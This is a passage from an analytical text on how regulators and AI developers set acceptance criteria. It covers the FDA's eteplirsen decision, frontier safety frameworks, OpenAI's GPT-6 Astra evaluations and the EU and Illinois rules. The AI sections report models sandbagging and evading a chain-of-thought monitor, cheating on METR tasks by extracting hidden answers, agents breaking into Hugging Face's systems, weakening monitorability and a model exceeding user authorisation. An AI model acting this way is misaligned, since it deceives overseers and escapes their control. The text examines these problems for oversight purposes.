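Woodcock accepted that the increase was small but considered it real. Patients with a milder form of the disease have more dystrophin, so even a small increase might help, and nobody knew the minimum needed. She argued that Congress had told the FDA to be flexible with rare and fatal diseases, and that rejecting a drug that worked would also harm patients, who could not wait for a better trial. According to the appeal documents, she was also concerned that Sarepta could not afford to continue its research without approval.

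Unger appealed. The agency's acting chief scientist, Luciana Borio, shared his view of the evidence, but Commissioner Robert Califf deferred to Woodcock. The FDA approved the drug that September, with a label stating that a clinical benefit had not been established.

Both sides had the same measurements and disagreed about what "reasonably likely" required. Woodcock had the authority to settle the disagreement, and her argument about the harm a false rejection would do was serious. Her concern for Sarepta's finances was a weaker reason, since a company's need for money is not evidence that its drug works. Outsiders can separate the two arguments only because the FDA published the documents.

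### Writing the criterion down before the result

A reviewer who lacks a published criterion can write her own. Before opening the test report, she records which results she would accept, which she would reject and why, then dates the note and gives it to someone who can't change it. For Boeing's 787 battery, a reviewer might have written that she would accept the design only if a test forced a short circuit in one cell and the neighbouring cells stayed cool. She would then have rejected a report without that test, however reassuring its other results were.

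Uhlmann and Cohen (2005) tested this idea in an experiment on hiring. Participants chose between candidates for police chief, some with practical experience and some with more education. They tended to decide that the job required whichever of these the male candidate had. When participants had to commit to criteria before learning the candidate's sex, the bias disappeared. The participants were not professional regulators, but a reviewer who changes the pass mark to fit a result makes the same mistake.

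Further evidence comes from large heart trials funded by the US government, which Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials reported a significant benefit on their main outcome. After 2000, when researchers had to register that outcome in advance, only 2 of 25 did. Other things changed over the same period, so registration may not explain the whole drop. Since the Mayfield case, the FBI has also required a form of precommitment. Its examiners must document the features of a crime-scene print before they look at the suspect's.

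Recording a criterion in private notes takes a reviewer little effort, although it gives applicants no guidance. If something unexpected happens, such as a failure nobody had considered, she can add a dated amendment and explain it, as AI evaluators do when they refine a scoring guide. But if reviewers amend most of their notes after seeing the results, the notes no longer constrain their judgement.

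### Accepting a product for now

A regulator with weak evidence can accept a product for a limited period, or on condition that its maker collects better evidence. This makes sense if the product will probably help and the regulator can withdraw it quickly.

Suppose a new treatment has a 60% chance of working. Each year on the market, it does 100 units of good if it works and 80 units of harm if it doesn't. A trial that settles the question takes three years. Compared with waiting for the trial, accepting the treatment now is worth on average:

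3 × (0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 80) = 84

If a failed treatment stays on sale for another four years, the expected extra harm is 0.4 × 80 × 4 = 128, and early acceptance does more harm than good. The harm equals the benefit at about 2.6 years.

Withdrawing a drug's approval can take four years after a trial finds no benefit. The FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011. A large follow-up trial found no benefit, and its results became known in 2019. The manufacturer contested withdrawal, and the drug remained approved until April 2023.

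Follow-up trials also tend to be late. The US health department's inspector general found in 2022 that 104 drug approvals of this type still had unfinished trials, and about a third of them had missed a planned completion date. Sarepta was supposed to report on eteplirsen by 2021 but missed that date. A company already selling its drug has little reason to hurry, and patients may not want to join a trial where they could get a placebo instead of the drug.

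Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024) followed 46 cancer approvals for more than five years. Only 43% had shown a clinical benefit in a follow-up trial, yet the FDA had converted 63% to regular approval. Some of the unproven drugs may work, but conditional acceptance had clearly not produced the later evidence that was supposed to justify it. A 2022 law lets the FDA require that a follow-up trial be under way before it approves a drug, and lets it withdraw approval faster.

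A fixed expiry date is stronger than a condition because the product leaves the market unless the regulator renews its approval, so the applicant has to act quickly. It works for a pill, whose sales a regulator can stop, but is poorly suited to products that are hard to remove once installed. Hip implants may already be in 50,000 patients, and the owners of a finished tower have already paid for its cladding.

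### Decisions that guide later ones

Published decisions help reviewers treat similar cases alike and can make later cases cheaper to decide, as in the earlier break-even example. But the regulator has to remove trade secrets and explain each case clearly enough for an outsider to follow.

A published decision can also spread a mistake. After approving eteplirsen, the FDA gave accelerated approval to three more Duchenne drugs because they increased dystrophin. In 2025, a follow-up trial of two of them missed its main goal. This doesn't prove that the two drugs are useless, and they raised dystrophin more than eteplirsen had. But the FDA's judgement about eteplirsen had become an accepted basis for approving similar drugs before anyone had confirmed that eteplirsen worked.

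Regulators can label a decision as provisional and state which facts it depended on. Reviewers can then use it as a precedent for similar products and stop following it if those facts change. Without a record of those facts, they can only compare products by how much they look alike, which is how a knee implant came to be judged as a surgical mesh.

### Who appoints the reviewers

All of these procedures depend on people who can reach an unwelcome conclusion without being penalised for it, and they remain weakest at ensuring that independence. In Cooke's method, whoever selects the panel and the test questions can influence which experts get the most weight. Plant owners usually pay for SSHAC studies of their own sites. A peer review panel that attends every workshop for three years learns a great deal about the study but may become reluctant to reject work it helped to shape. In Britain,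 the company appoints its own nuclear safety committee.

Outside experts often have ties to industry, and fees from drug companies pay for most of the FDA's drug reviews. A regulator can reduce industry's influence by choosing the reviewers itself and charging the applicant a fee that doesn't depend on the verdict. It can also publish the experts' advice in full, which makes it easier to notice when they were chosen for the answer they were likely to give.

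Government can threaten independence too. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to cut the ACRS to the minimum the law requires and to focus the committee's licensing reviews on "truly novel or noteworthy" issues. Some narrowing is defensible, since 15 experts add little by reading a routine application. But the NRC, whose work the committee exists to check, now has more say over what counts as novel.

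The following month, the president dismissed NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson years before his term ended, without giving a public reason. Fixed terms are supposed to let commissioners make unpopular decisions. A commissioner who is inclined to reject a reactor that the White House supports must now consider that she could be fired for it. Peer review panels and dissent procedures don't protect her from that.

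## How AI developers decide without pass marks

A company that develops an AI model usually decides for itself whether the model is safe enough to release. A drug company has to persuade the FDA and a reactor's owner has to persuade the NRC, but an AI developer's reviewers mostly work for the developer and apply criteria the developer wrote. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) counted twelve companies that had published such criteria after a summit in Seoul in 2024. The published documents, called frontier safety frameworks, describe how a company will identify and limit catastrophic risks from its models. Laws in the European Union and California now refer to them.

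### From a threshold in words to a release

A framework usually starts from capability thresholds. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September with the company's most capable model, shows how OpenAI uses such thresholds in deciding on a release. OpenAI has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches "High" if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known severe threat. It reaches "Critical" if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole engineering cycle without human involvement.

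OpenAI can't safely find out whether novices with Astra's help would succeed in making a weapon, so it uses proxy tests. Its staff suppose that novices fail mainly because they lack practical laboratory skill, and they ask the model to find mistakes in laboratory procedures. For the Critical threshold, they ask it to predict the results of biology experiments. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score that informs the verdict:

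| Proxy test | Capability threshold | Indicative score | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | High | 31% | 63% |
| Errors in published protocols | High | 54% | 45% |
| Practical know-how for each stage of making a weapon | High | 80% | 90% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | High | 36% | 63% |
| Packaging of virus shells | Critical | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Effects of mutations on a protein | Critical | 0.60 | 0.40 |
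| Entry of bat coronaviruses into cells | Critical | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Evolution of viruses that infect bacteria | Critical | 9.40 or lower | 12.58 |

Astra exceeded three of the four indicative scores for High and none of those for Critical. OpenAI therefore treated it as High, as a precaution. OpenAI gives no rule for combining the tests, so an outsider can't tell what it would have decided if Astra had exceeded only two of the scores for High.

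Most of the scores for High come from human experts. For the unpublished protocols, 12 scientists with PhDs took the test, and OpenAI used the 80th percentile of their results. With so few people, that percentile depends on the two or three best. The scores for Critical have a weaker basis, because nobody knows how well a model would have to predict these experiments before it became dangerous. OpenAI says three of the Critical scores were difficult to set, and it based them on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. It does not report testing those experts on questions with known answers, which Cooke's method would require.

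OpenAI introduced the same three tests in the document that reports Astra's results. Readers therefore have to trust that the staff chose the indicative scores before they saw those results. For two of the tests this matters little, because Astra fell so far below the indicative score that a somewhat lower one would have led to the same verdict. Astra came closer on the virus shell test, which OpenAI had used before, and would have exceeded an indicative score of 0.50.

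After deciding which threshold a model has reached, OpenAI's staff judge whether its safeguards reduce the risk enough. They write an internal report, which includes details that could help an attacker. The company's Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership decides, and the public gets a summary.

### What a low score can rule out

Proxy tests are better at ruling out a danger than at confirming one. A model that can't explain why an experiment failed will probably be of little use to a novice who wants to make a weapon, but even a perfect written explanation may not help someone who has never done lab work.

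Suppose that 20% of new models are dangerous in some respect. A good proxy test gives a high score to 95% of the dangerous models and 30% of the others. After a low score, the chance that the model is dangerous falls from 20% to 2%:

(0.2 × 0.05) / (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.7) ≈ 0.02

After a high score it rises only to 44%, so the model is still more likely to be harmless. The test becomes less useful as models improve, or if dangerous models do worse than they could:

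| State of the test | Dangerous models that score high | Other models that score high | Chance of danger after a low score | Chance of danger after a high score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working well | 95% | 30% | 2% | 44% |
| Saturated | 95% | 95% | 20% | 20% |
| Dangerous models underperform | 50% | 30% | 15% | 29% |

A test is saturated when nearly every new model does well on it. The developer then learns nothing from the result and has to rely on newer tests or on experts to reach a verdict. OpenAI has retired both automated tests it used to assess High capability in cybersecurity because they were saturated, and it may retire two of the four biology tests for the same reason.

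Models can underperform for innocent reasons, such as a poor prompt, and OpenAI warns that its evaluations give only a lower bound on what a model can do. One of its retired biology tests gave Astra five candidate proteins and asked which would bind to a target. Exactly one would, but Astra was not told this. It scored 0.0%, while picking one protein at random should score about 20%. The score probably reflects how Astra interpreted the task as well as what it knows about proteins, so it is weak evidence that the model lacks the skill.

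A model could also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do this on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. A monitor read the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before answering. When OpenAI also told Astra to evade detection, the monitor caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly 100% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. This isn't evidence that Astra sandbags without being told to. But OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably catch covert sandbagging, which weakens any argument that relies on a low score.

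Developers often respond to a high score by adding safeguards against any danger they can't rule out, as though it were real. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for its model Claude Opus 4 reports that the company could not rule out that the model would help people obtain biological and similar weapons to the degree its framework calls ASL-3, so it released the model with ASL-3 safeguards. This precautionary rule puts the burden of proof on the developer, much as a guard band does. As tests saturate, however, developers can rule out less and less, until every new model gets the same precautions whatever it can do. They then need a way to recognise the next threshold, for which the tests are newer and the indicative scores more speculative.

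### What counts as a success

Even with a clear indicative score, someone must decide how to count odd results before reaching a verdict. Astra correctly answered 38 of the 60 questions about practical know-how, or 63%, which is below the indicative score of 80%. But OpenAI trains its models to refuse dangerous questions, and a refusal doesn't show that the model lacks the answer. OpenAI therefore counts the 16 refusals as successes, which raises the result to 90%. SecureBio, a non-profit that also tested Astra, leaves refused questions out of its own scores. That method would give 38 out of 44 here, or 86%.

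OpenAI had used its method in earlier system cards, so it did not choose the method to suit Astra. Counting refusals as successes is also the cautious choice, because it can only make the model look more dangerous.

METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, faced a harder version of the problem with GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes half of the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

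Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 40 hours. It solves three, cheats on five and fails two. If cheating counts as failure, the success rate is 30%, so the time horizon is shorter than 40 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 80% and the horizon is longer. If the evaluators discard the five cheating attempts, the rate is 60%, but it is based on only five tasks.

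METR calculated Sol's horizon in all three ways. The last three columns below apply an invented criterion, under which a developer must add safeguards once the horizon exceeds 20 hours:

| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval | Act if the estimate is above 20 hours | Act only if the whole interval is above | Act unless the whole interval is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No | No | Yes |
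| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes | No | Yes |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Yes | Unknown | Yes |

The same test runs can therefore lead to either verdict, depending on how the evaluators count cheating and how much uncertainty they accept. Transformer points out that the lowest figure puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while the highest is nearly seven working weeks.

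METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, which is sensible if the question is whether a model can do a programmer's job, because an answer obtained by cheating is worthless to an employer. But if the question is whether a model could break out of its developer's restrictions, the cheating may be the most important result of the test. So the right way to count cheating depends on which danger the capability threshold describes.

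METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which both suggested that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. METR was open about substituting expert judgement for a failed measurement. Its conclusion may well be right, but it would be hard to defend against someone who expected a sudden jump in capabilities, because the past trend can't rule one out.

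### GPT-6 Astra's path to "Critical"

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws (zero-days) in "many hardened real-world critical systems", meaning systems with extra protection against attack, without human help. The second is to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI published these conditions in its framework, so anyone could read them before the verdict, but they contain no number.

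OpenAI changed its verdict on Astra within a month. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. By 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited preliminary evidence that the model "may meet" the Critical threshold. On 1 September, OpenAI stated in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model did meet the threshold, and it released the model two days later.

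The automated tests contributed less to this verdict than their scores suggest. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in a web browser's code into working attacks. But OpenAI suspected that some of the answers were in Astra's training data. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different one and used that. OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better on it than Sol, and also found two zero-days (previously unknown flaws).

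OpenAI's experts then gave Astra a browser and an operating system to attack in a laboratory. They supervised the work but could not offer ideas. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts later found that this version of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. Adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours. Astra developed a working attack on the operating system within 12 hours.

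Irregular, a security company, got a less dramatic result. Astra solved 86 of the company's 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws, while Sol solved 34. But Astra solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

A sceptical reviewer could have used these results to argue against the designation, since two targets are hardly "many" and the model did not breach Irregular's fully hardened targets. The two groups' results may differ because they meant different things by "hardened", or because OpenAI gave the model more time and computing power. Another reviewer could reply that nobody should wait for a model to break into a dozen major systems before calling it dangerous. OpenAI's cautious reading was reasonable because underestimating such a model could do far more harm than overestimating it.

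Outsiders will eventually be able to check some of this evidence. OpenAI is reporting the flaws to the companies and volunteers who maintain the software, and they can confirm that the flaws were real. For now, OpenAI is withholding the products' names to protect their users. Outsiders can run several of the public tests, but OpenAI initially limited access to Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers, so most people can't reproduce the scores.

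### Judging the safeguards

OpenAI released Astra despite its Critical label. The company's framework allows the release of such a model if the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The release therefore depended on a phrase as open-ended as "adequate protection".

Much of the published evidence compares Astra with Sol. In tests with jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into helping with something forbidden, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for cyberattack help, while Sol refused 59%. This is a big improvement, but OpenAI does not explain what refusal rate would have been too low. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried 20 times would get through at least once with a probability of 83%:

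1 − 0.915²⁰ ≈ 0.83

Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other defences behind the model's refusals, including automated monitors and restrictions on risky accounts. The calculation shows only that 91.5% could be ample or far too low, depending on how well those other defences work. Doing better than Sol is not enough either, because Sol had not reached the Critical threshold, and a more dangerous model needs safeguards good enough for its own abilities.

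OpenAI also had to judge whether Astra might attack systems without being asked. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. OpenAI then built "honeypot" tests, which tempt a model to attack the surrounding security system instead of doing its assigned task. Sol attacked in 56% of these tests and Astra in none.

A model that shows no failures in testing may still misbehave occasionally. If OpenAI had run 100 independent tests, a model that misbehaved 3% of the time would have had about a 5% chance of passing them all. Six days after the release, OpenAI amended the system card to stress that observing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

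In June, METR had found Sol's open misbehaviour partly reassuring, because it showed that OpenAI could detect such problems and was willing to report them. If later models misbehaved much less, METR wrote, it might become more worried, since they might have learned to hide it. By that reasoning, Astra's clean record could reflect either better training or better concealment, and the honeypot score can't be used to tell which. Concealment is harder to dismiss because Astra is better able to control what its chain of thought reveals. OpenAI did find other signs of improvement. For instance, Astra drew roughly half as many serious flags as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, though those flags also depend on monitoring.

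### The model OpenAI held back

At the end of September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what its users had authorised. So a company can reject a model on its own judgement even when it has a strong commercial interest in releasing it.

The capability thresholds could not have settled this case because they describe what a model can do, and the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra was how it tended to behave. By then, OpenAI had introduced "blocking" alignment evaluations, which a model has to pass before wider use inside the company. The Astra system card describes this internal process but gives no passing score. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, refers to the decision to hold the model back but states no criterion for it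 either.

A rejection is also harder for outsiders to examine than a release. Anyone with a subscription can look for faults in a released model, but only OpenAI and its chosen testers can find out how often GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its authority. Drugs rejected by the FDA were hard to study for the same reason. Without that rate, nobody can tell whether OpenAI has become stricter since it released Astra or whether the new model was much worse.

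ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has since promised METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire access to unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. These outside groups may be able to check whether OpenAI describes its results correctly, but they will still have no published pass mark to compare those results with.

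### Comparison with earlier models

Anthropic often avoids having to decide how much capability is too much by comparing a new model with a more capable one it has already assessed. Its *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) concluded that the model did not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model, and its *System Card* for Claude Sonnet 5 (June 2026) made a similar comparison. The *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) reported that the model was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had judged to pose very low alignment risk, and that it showed no new concerning properties.

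This resembles the substantial equivalence standard that the FDA uses for medical devices, except that the developer also makes the decision. Outsiders can check the claim about overall capability by running the same public tests on Opus 5 and Fable 5, since both are on general sale.

However, models with equal overall capability may not be equally dangerous. Their ranking can change from one test to the next, as SecureBio's results for two OpenAI models show. Astra got the highest score SecureBio had ever seen on one virology test, but on another biology test it scored 61.6%, below Sol's 67.6%. A reviewer who averaged such results could miss an increase in the one ability that matters for a weapon.

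Fable 5, the model used for comparison, also had a short record. An aircraft manufacturer can point to decades of flights by an earlier design, but Fable 5's system card dated only from June. If Anthropic had misjudged Fable 5, six weeks of use might not have revealed the mistake, and the assessment of Opus 5 would have repeated it. Comparing each new model with earlier ones can also hide gradual change. Anthropic rated Sonnet 5's alignment risk as very low but higher than that of previous Sonnet models.

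In 2025, Anthropic used a numerical rule to decide whether comparing a new model with an earlier one was enough. The new model needed another round of testing if it was "notably more capable", which Anthropic defined as at least a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with better methods. It also needed new tests if six months' worth of improvements in drawing out a model's abilities had accumulated. Claude Opus 4.1 met neither condition relative to Opus 4, so Anthropic did not have to test it further, but it ran some tests voluntarily.

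A rule like this is easy to apply, but small changes can accumulate, as they can in a chain of medical devices. If a company compares each model only with its immediate predecessor, three successive 3.9-fold increases amount to a 59-fold increase (3.9³) without triggering a test. Anthropic had tested Opus 4 extensively, so the problem did not arise with Opus 4.1.

Outside evaluators rely on similar comparisons. METR accepted another OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, as a "low-risk incremental improvement" on a model it had already examined. The new model's estimated time horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes fitted the existing trend. This argument was stronger than the later one for Sol because METR had a usable measurement of the improvement.

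A developer can also change the threshold itself. The AI commentator thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, argues that Anthropic did this for new chemical and biological weapons. By this account, the threshold used to cover models that could "significantly help threat actors" and now covers those that can "functionally substitute for scarce human expertise" at the level of world-leading specialists. A model that could save a skilled team a year of work but not replace its best virologist might have crossed the old threshold and would probably not cross the new one.

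Anthropic called the change a clarification in the system card but a revision in its framework, as thezvi points out. The narrower wording may be easier to test, since evaluators can compare a model with named kinds of expert. But it is also harder for a model to meet, so the change could reverse a verdict, and "clarification" describes it poorly. Critics could notice the change only because Anthropic publishes its framework.

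In *Claude Opus 4.6* (thezvi), the same commentator considers Anthropic's decision to release that model correct, but argues that the process behind it is breaking down and can't be relied on for later models. The distinction is fair, because a company can make several good decisions in a row on weak grounds, especially while its models are not yet dangerous enough for a mistake to matter.

### What the frameworks promise

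Stelling and colleagues examined how far the twelve frameworks bind the companies that wrote them. They scored each framework against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

They looked for a chain of commitments that would let an outsider predict a company's decision. The company first states how much risk it will accept, as a probability and severity of harm. It then sets a measurable warning level for the model and a measurable level its safeguards must reach in response. For instance, if a model exceeds a certain score on a virology test, the safeguards must stop a certain share of attacks. If the company can't reach that level, it pauses.

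Every company scored below 25% on the first link, which is stating how much risk it would accept. Many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition. Most companies wrote that they "may consider" serious steps such as pausing development, or would act "as appropriate", and often did not make clear who would make the final decision. Several measured their risk against that of competitors, which would allow the whole industry to lower its standards together.

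The researchers had to use judgement to award these scores, and they assessed whether a commitment was present, not whether it was good. A company with a precise but badly chosen number could outscore one with sensible experts and vague wording. A company's practice may also differ from its framework. Some of the documents have changed since the study appeared in December 2025. Anthropic, for example, moved to a new version of its policy in early 2026, and it now also publishes risk reports, planned for every three to six months, that go further than its system cards.

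### Why developers keep their discretion

The developers' best argument against fixed pass marks is that their tests go out of date quickly. If OpenAI had tied its cybersecurity safeguards to a score on the two tests it later retired, every strong new model would now exceed that score, and the rule could no longer distinguish Sol from Astra. This matches the case in the earlier break-even example where technology changes so fast that a rule needs rewriting before it breaks even. OpenAI says it expects to change its methods and indicative scores for biology as it learns more.

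Developers also have to prepare for abilities that no model has yet shown. A nuclear regulator can study how pumps have failed, but nobody has watched an AI model help an expert create a new pathogen, so any limit set today is partly a guess. If the limit is too high, a company can cite it to justify releasing a dangerous model. Publishing full details of the safeguards would also help people get around them. Stelling and colleagues accept that vague wording may be a practical response to this uncertainty.

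These are good reasons to revise numbers often and to keep some details private. They don't explain why a company can't name the person who makes the final decision or arrange an internal audit, which requires no new science. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was also zero. A company that matched the best existing practice on each point of risk governance would score 75%, against a median of 20%, so most developers could do much better by copying one another.

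Some people inside the companies want shared limits too. The Stack quotes Micah Carroll, who works on preparedness at OpenAI, as saying it is in everyone's interest to "agree on shared bounds for monitorability", meaning how well people can detect misbehaviour by watching a model's reasoning and actions. Britain's AI Security Institute had found that Astra could follow instructions about what its chain of thought should contain in 93% of cases, up from 48% for Sol. Carroll called the loss of monitorability important and warned of a race to the bottom. OpenAI had measured the decline and reported it in the system card, but had no agreed limit to compare it with, and released the model.

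## Outside review of AI models without agreed criteria

By late 2026, several laws and agreements called for outside review of AI developers' work. Without agreed criteria for passing, a reviewer can check whether the developer did what it promised or judge for herself whether the model is safe enough. Most of the new arrangements give reviewers only the first task.

### The European Code of Practice

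In July 2025, the European Commission published a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks. The Code's safety chapter, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers the most capable of these models. The AI Act requires their providers to assess and reduce "systemic risks". Signing the Code is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must show that it complies with the Act in another way.

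Under Commitment 4, the provider both writes the acceptance criteria and applies them. For each risk, it must define measurable tiers that describe what a model can do, including at least one higher than the model has reached. The provider explains in its safety framework how it will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and why that method is good enough. It may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it has to hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risks again.

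Tiers are compulsory for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; large-scale cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. But the provider may use words such as "moderate" or "critical" instead of numbers to estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be.

The provider must also leave a safety margin, which serves the same purpose as a guard band in a laboratory. The margin must allow for improvements in the model after testing, tests that did not reveal everything the model can do, and safeguards that people find ways around. The Code requires an "appropriate" margin but does not specify its size.

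Suppose a provider sets a tier at 60% on a virology test, and the standard uncertainty of the score is 3 points. A guard band of 1.645 standard uncertainties lowers the highest acceptable score to about 55%. If users later tend to get 4 points more out of a model than the provider's testers did, the limit should be about 51%. A model that scores 53% would pass under the 55% limit but fail under the 51% limit. A competitor might set its tier at 75% on the same test and accept a model that scores 65%. Both companies could give reasons for their choices and claim to have followed the Code.

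A provider can also revise its tiers after seeing a model's scores, although it must log how and why. The log lets the regulator see that the pass mark moved, but does not prevent the change.

Qualified outside evaluators must normally test the model too, and the Code describes at least 20 working days as appropriate for most tests. If the provider searches properly and finds no suitable evaluators, it can go ahead without them but must allow for the extra uncertainty. When evaluators take part, the provider must report whether and how their findings influenced its decision, but it doesn't have to follow their advice.

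The provider may skip outside evaluation for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model. The new model must score no higher on relevant tests, apart from negligible differences, and must not raise materially different risks. As with medical devices, the oldest products get favourable treatment, since a model on sale before the Code appeared can serve as the reference without having gone through the Code's assessment, unless there are reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. But the Code handles flaws discovered later better than device regulation does, because if the reference model loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or complete the steps it skipped. A similar rule might have prompted a new review of the surgical meshes that descended from recalled ones.

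### What the Commission can contest

The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, mainly through its AI Office. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also require a provider to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

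The AI Office can use these powers most easily when a provider has left out something the Code calls for, such as a measurable tier for cyberattacks or a safety margin, because it can point to the relevant sentence. It can also reject a weak justification, for instance if the provider set its tier at 75% only because a competitor had done so.

A dispute over the number would be harder for the Commission. No European document sets the tier for a virology test at 60% rather than 75%, so the Commission would have to defend its own expert judgement against the provider's. It could still win, because the Act makes the provider responsible for reducing systemic risk and the Commission can run its own tests. But the provider would know much more about the model, and in its first case the Commission would have no earlier decisions of this kind to build on.

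The AI Office also sees most of the evidence late. Under the Code, it receives the provider's full report on a model by the time the model goes on sale. The provider can take up to 15 working days longer if the Office considers it to be acting in good faith and the provider has submitted an interim report explaining its reasons for proceeding. Unlike a reactor's owner, who has to wait for the NRC's permission, an AI provider can release its model and defend the decision afterwards.

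### Thresholds defined beforehand

The AI Act has different rules for "high-risk" systems, which are those intended for particular sensitive uses, such as selecting job applicants. Article 9 requires the provider to test such a system before sale, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the provider has defined in advance and that suit the system's purpose. Like a reviewer's dated note, defining the thresholds in advance keeps the provider from choosing a pass mark to fit the result.

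Article 9 doesn't set the thresholds. European standards bodies are preparing technical standards to support the Act, and a company that follows a standard the Commission has formally recognised will be presumed to comply. But Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the coming standard on accuracy to leave the threshold largely to the companies. If it does, a company selling recruitment software will have to decide in advance how many good applicants the software may wrongly reject, and it could lawfully choose a figure that its competitors would consider far too high.

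### Findings from government institutes

The UK AI Security Institute tests advanced models, often before their release and with the developer's cooperation. In 2026 it reported findings on GPT-6 Astra but did not give a verdict. For example, it reported how well the model could control the content of its chain of thought, and OpenAI decided how to respond.

Calibration laboratories also leave the verdict to the customer, but with AI the company that built the product makes the decision. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute page, the people who drafted the Code's safety chapter praise the institute's expertise but point out that it has no regulation to enforce.

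The institute's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of NIST and also relies on developers' cooperation. In June 2026, President Trump ordered a framework for reviewing the most advanced models before release, but PPC Land (2026) reports that the framework is also voluntary. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google described the order as an important step, according to Fortune (2026).

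Findings without a verdict can still reveal a danger the developer missed, and a developer that releases a model despite a worrying published result has to expect questions. But if the developer and the institute agree on every measurement and disagree about whether the model is safe enough, the developer's view prevails.

### Illinois audits the promises

Illinois was the first American state to make large AI developers hire an outside auditor. The House passed the bill, SB 315, by 110 votes to none (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and the governor signed it in July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the audit requirement covers developers that build the most capable models and earned more than $500 million in the preceding year. Annual audits start in 2028.

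The law requires these developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says that the auditor examines the developer's internal controls and its compliance with the law. According to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), the auditor must decide whether the developer has "substantially complied", identify material deviations and make recommendations. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the developer has to show the auditor unredacted versions of the documents it publishes.

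In the virology example, this auditor could discover that the developer never ran the test, or ran it and ignored a failing score. Both would be serious, and outsiders who read only a system card might never find out. But if the developer promised to act above 55% and the model scored 53%, the auditor would have no deviation to report. If she thinks that 40% is already dangerous, she could say so in her recommendations.

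CNHI reports that during the debate, a representative of TechNet, a technology trade group, complained that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations". Whether they do will depend largely on how developers word their frameworks. An auditor can check a promise to add safeguards above 55% without much judgement. If the developer promises "appropriate" measures, the auditor has to decide what is appropriate or accept almost anything the developer did.

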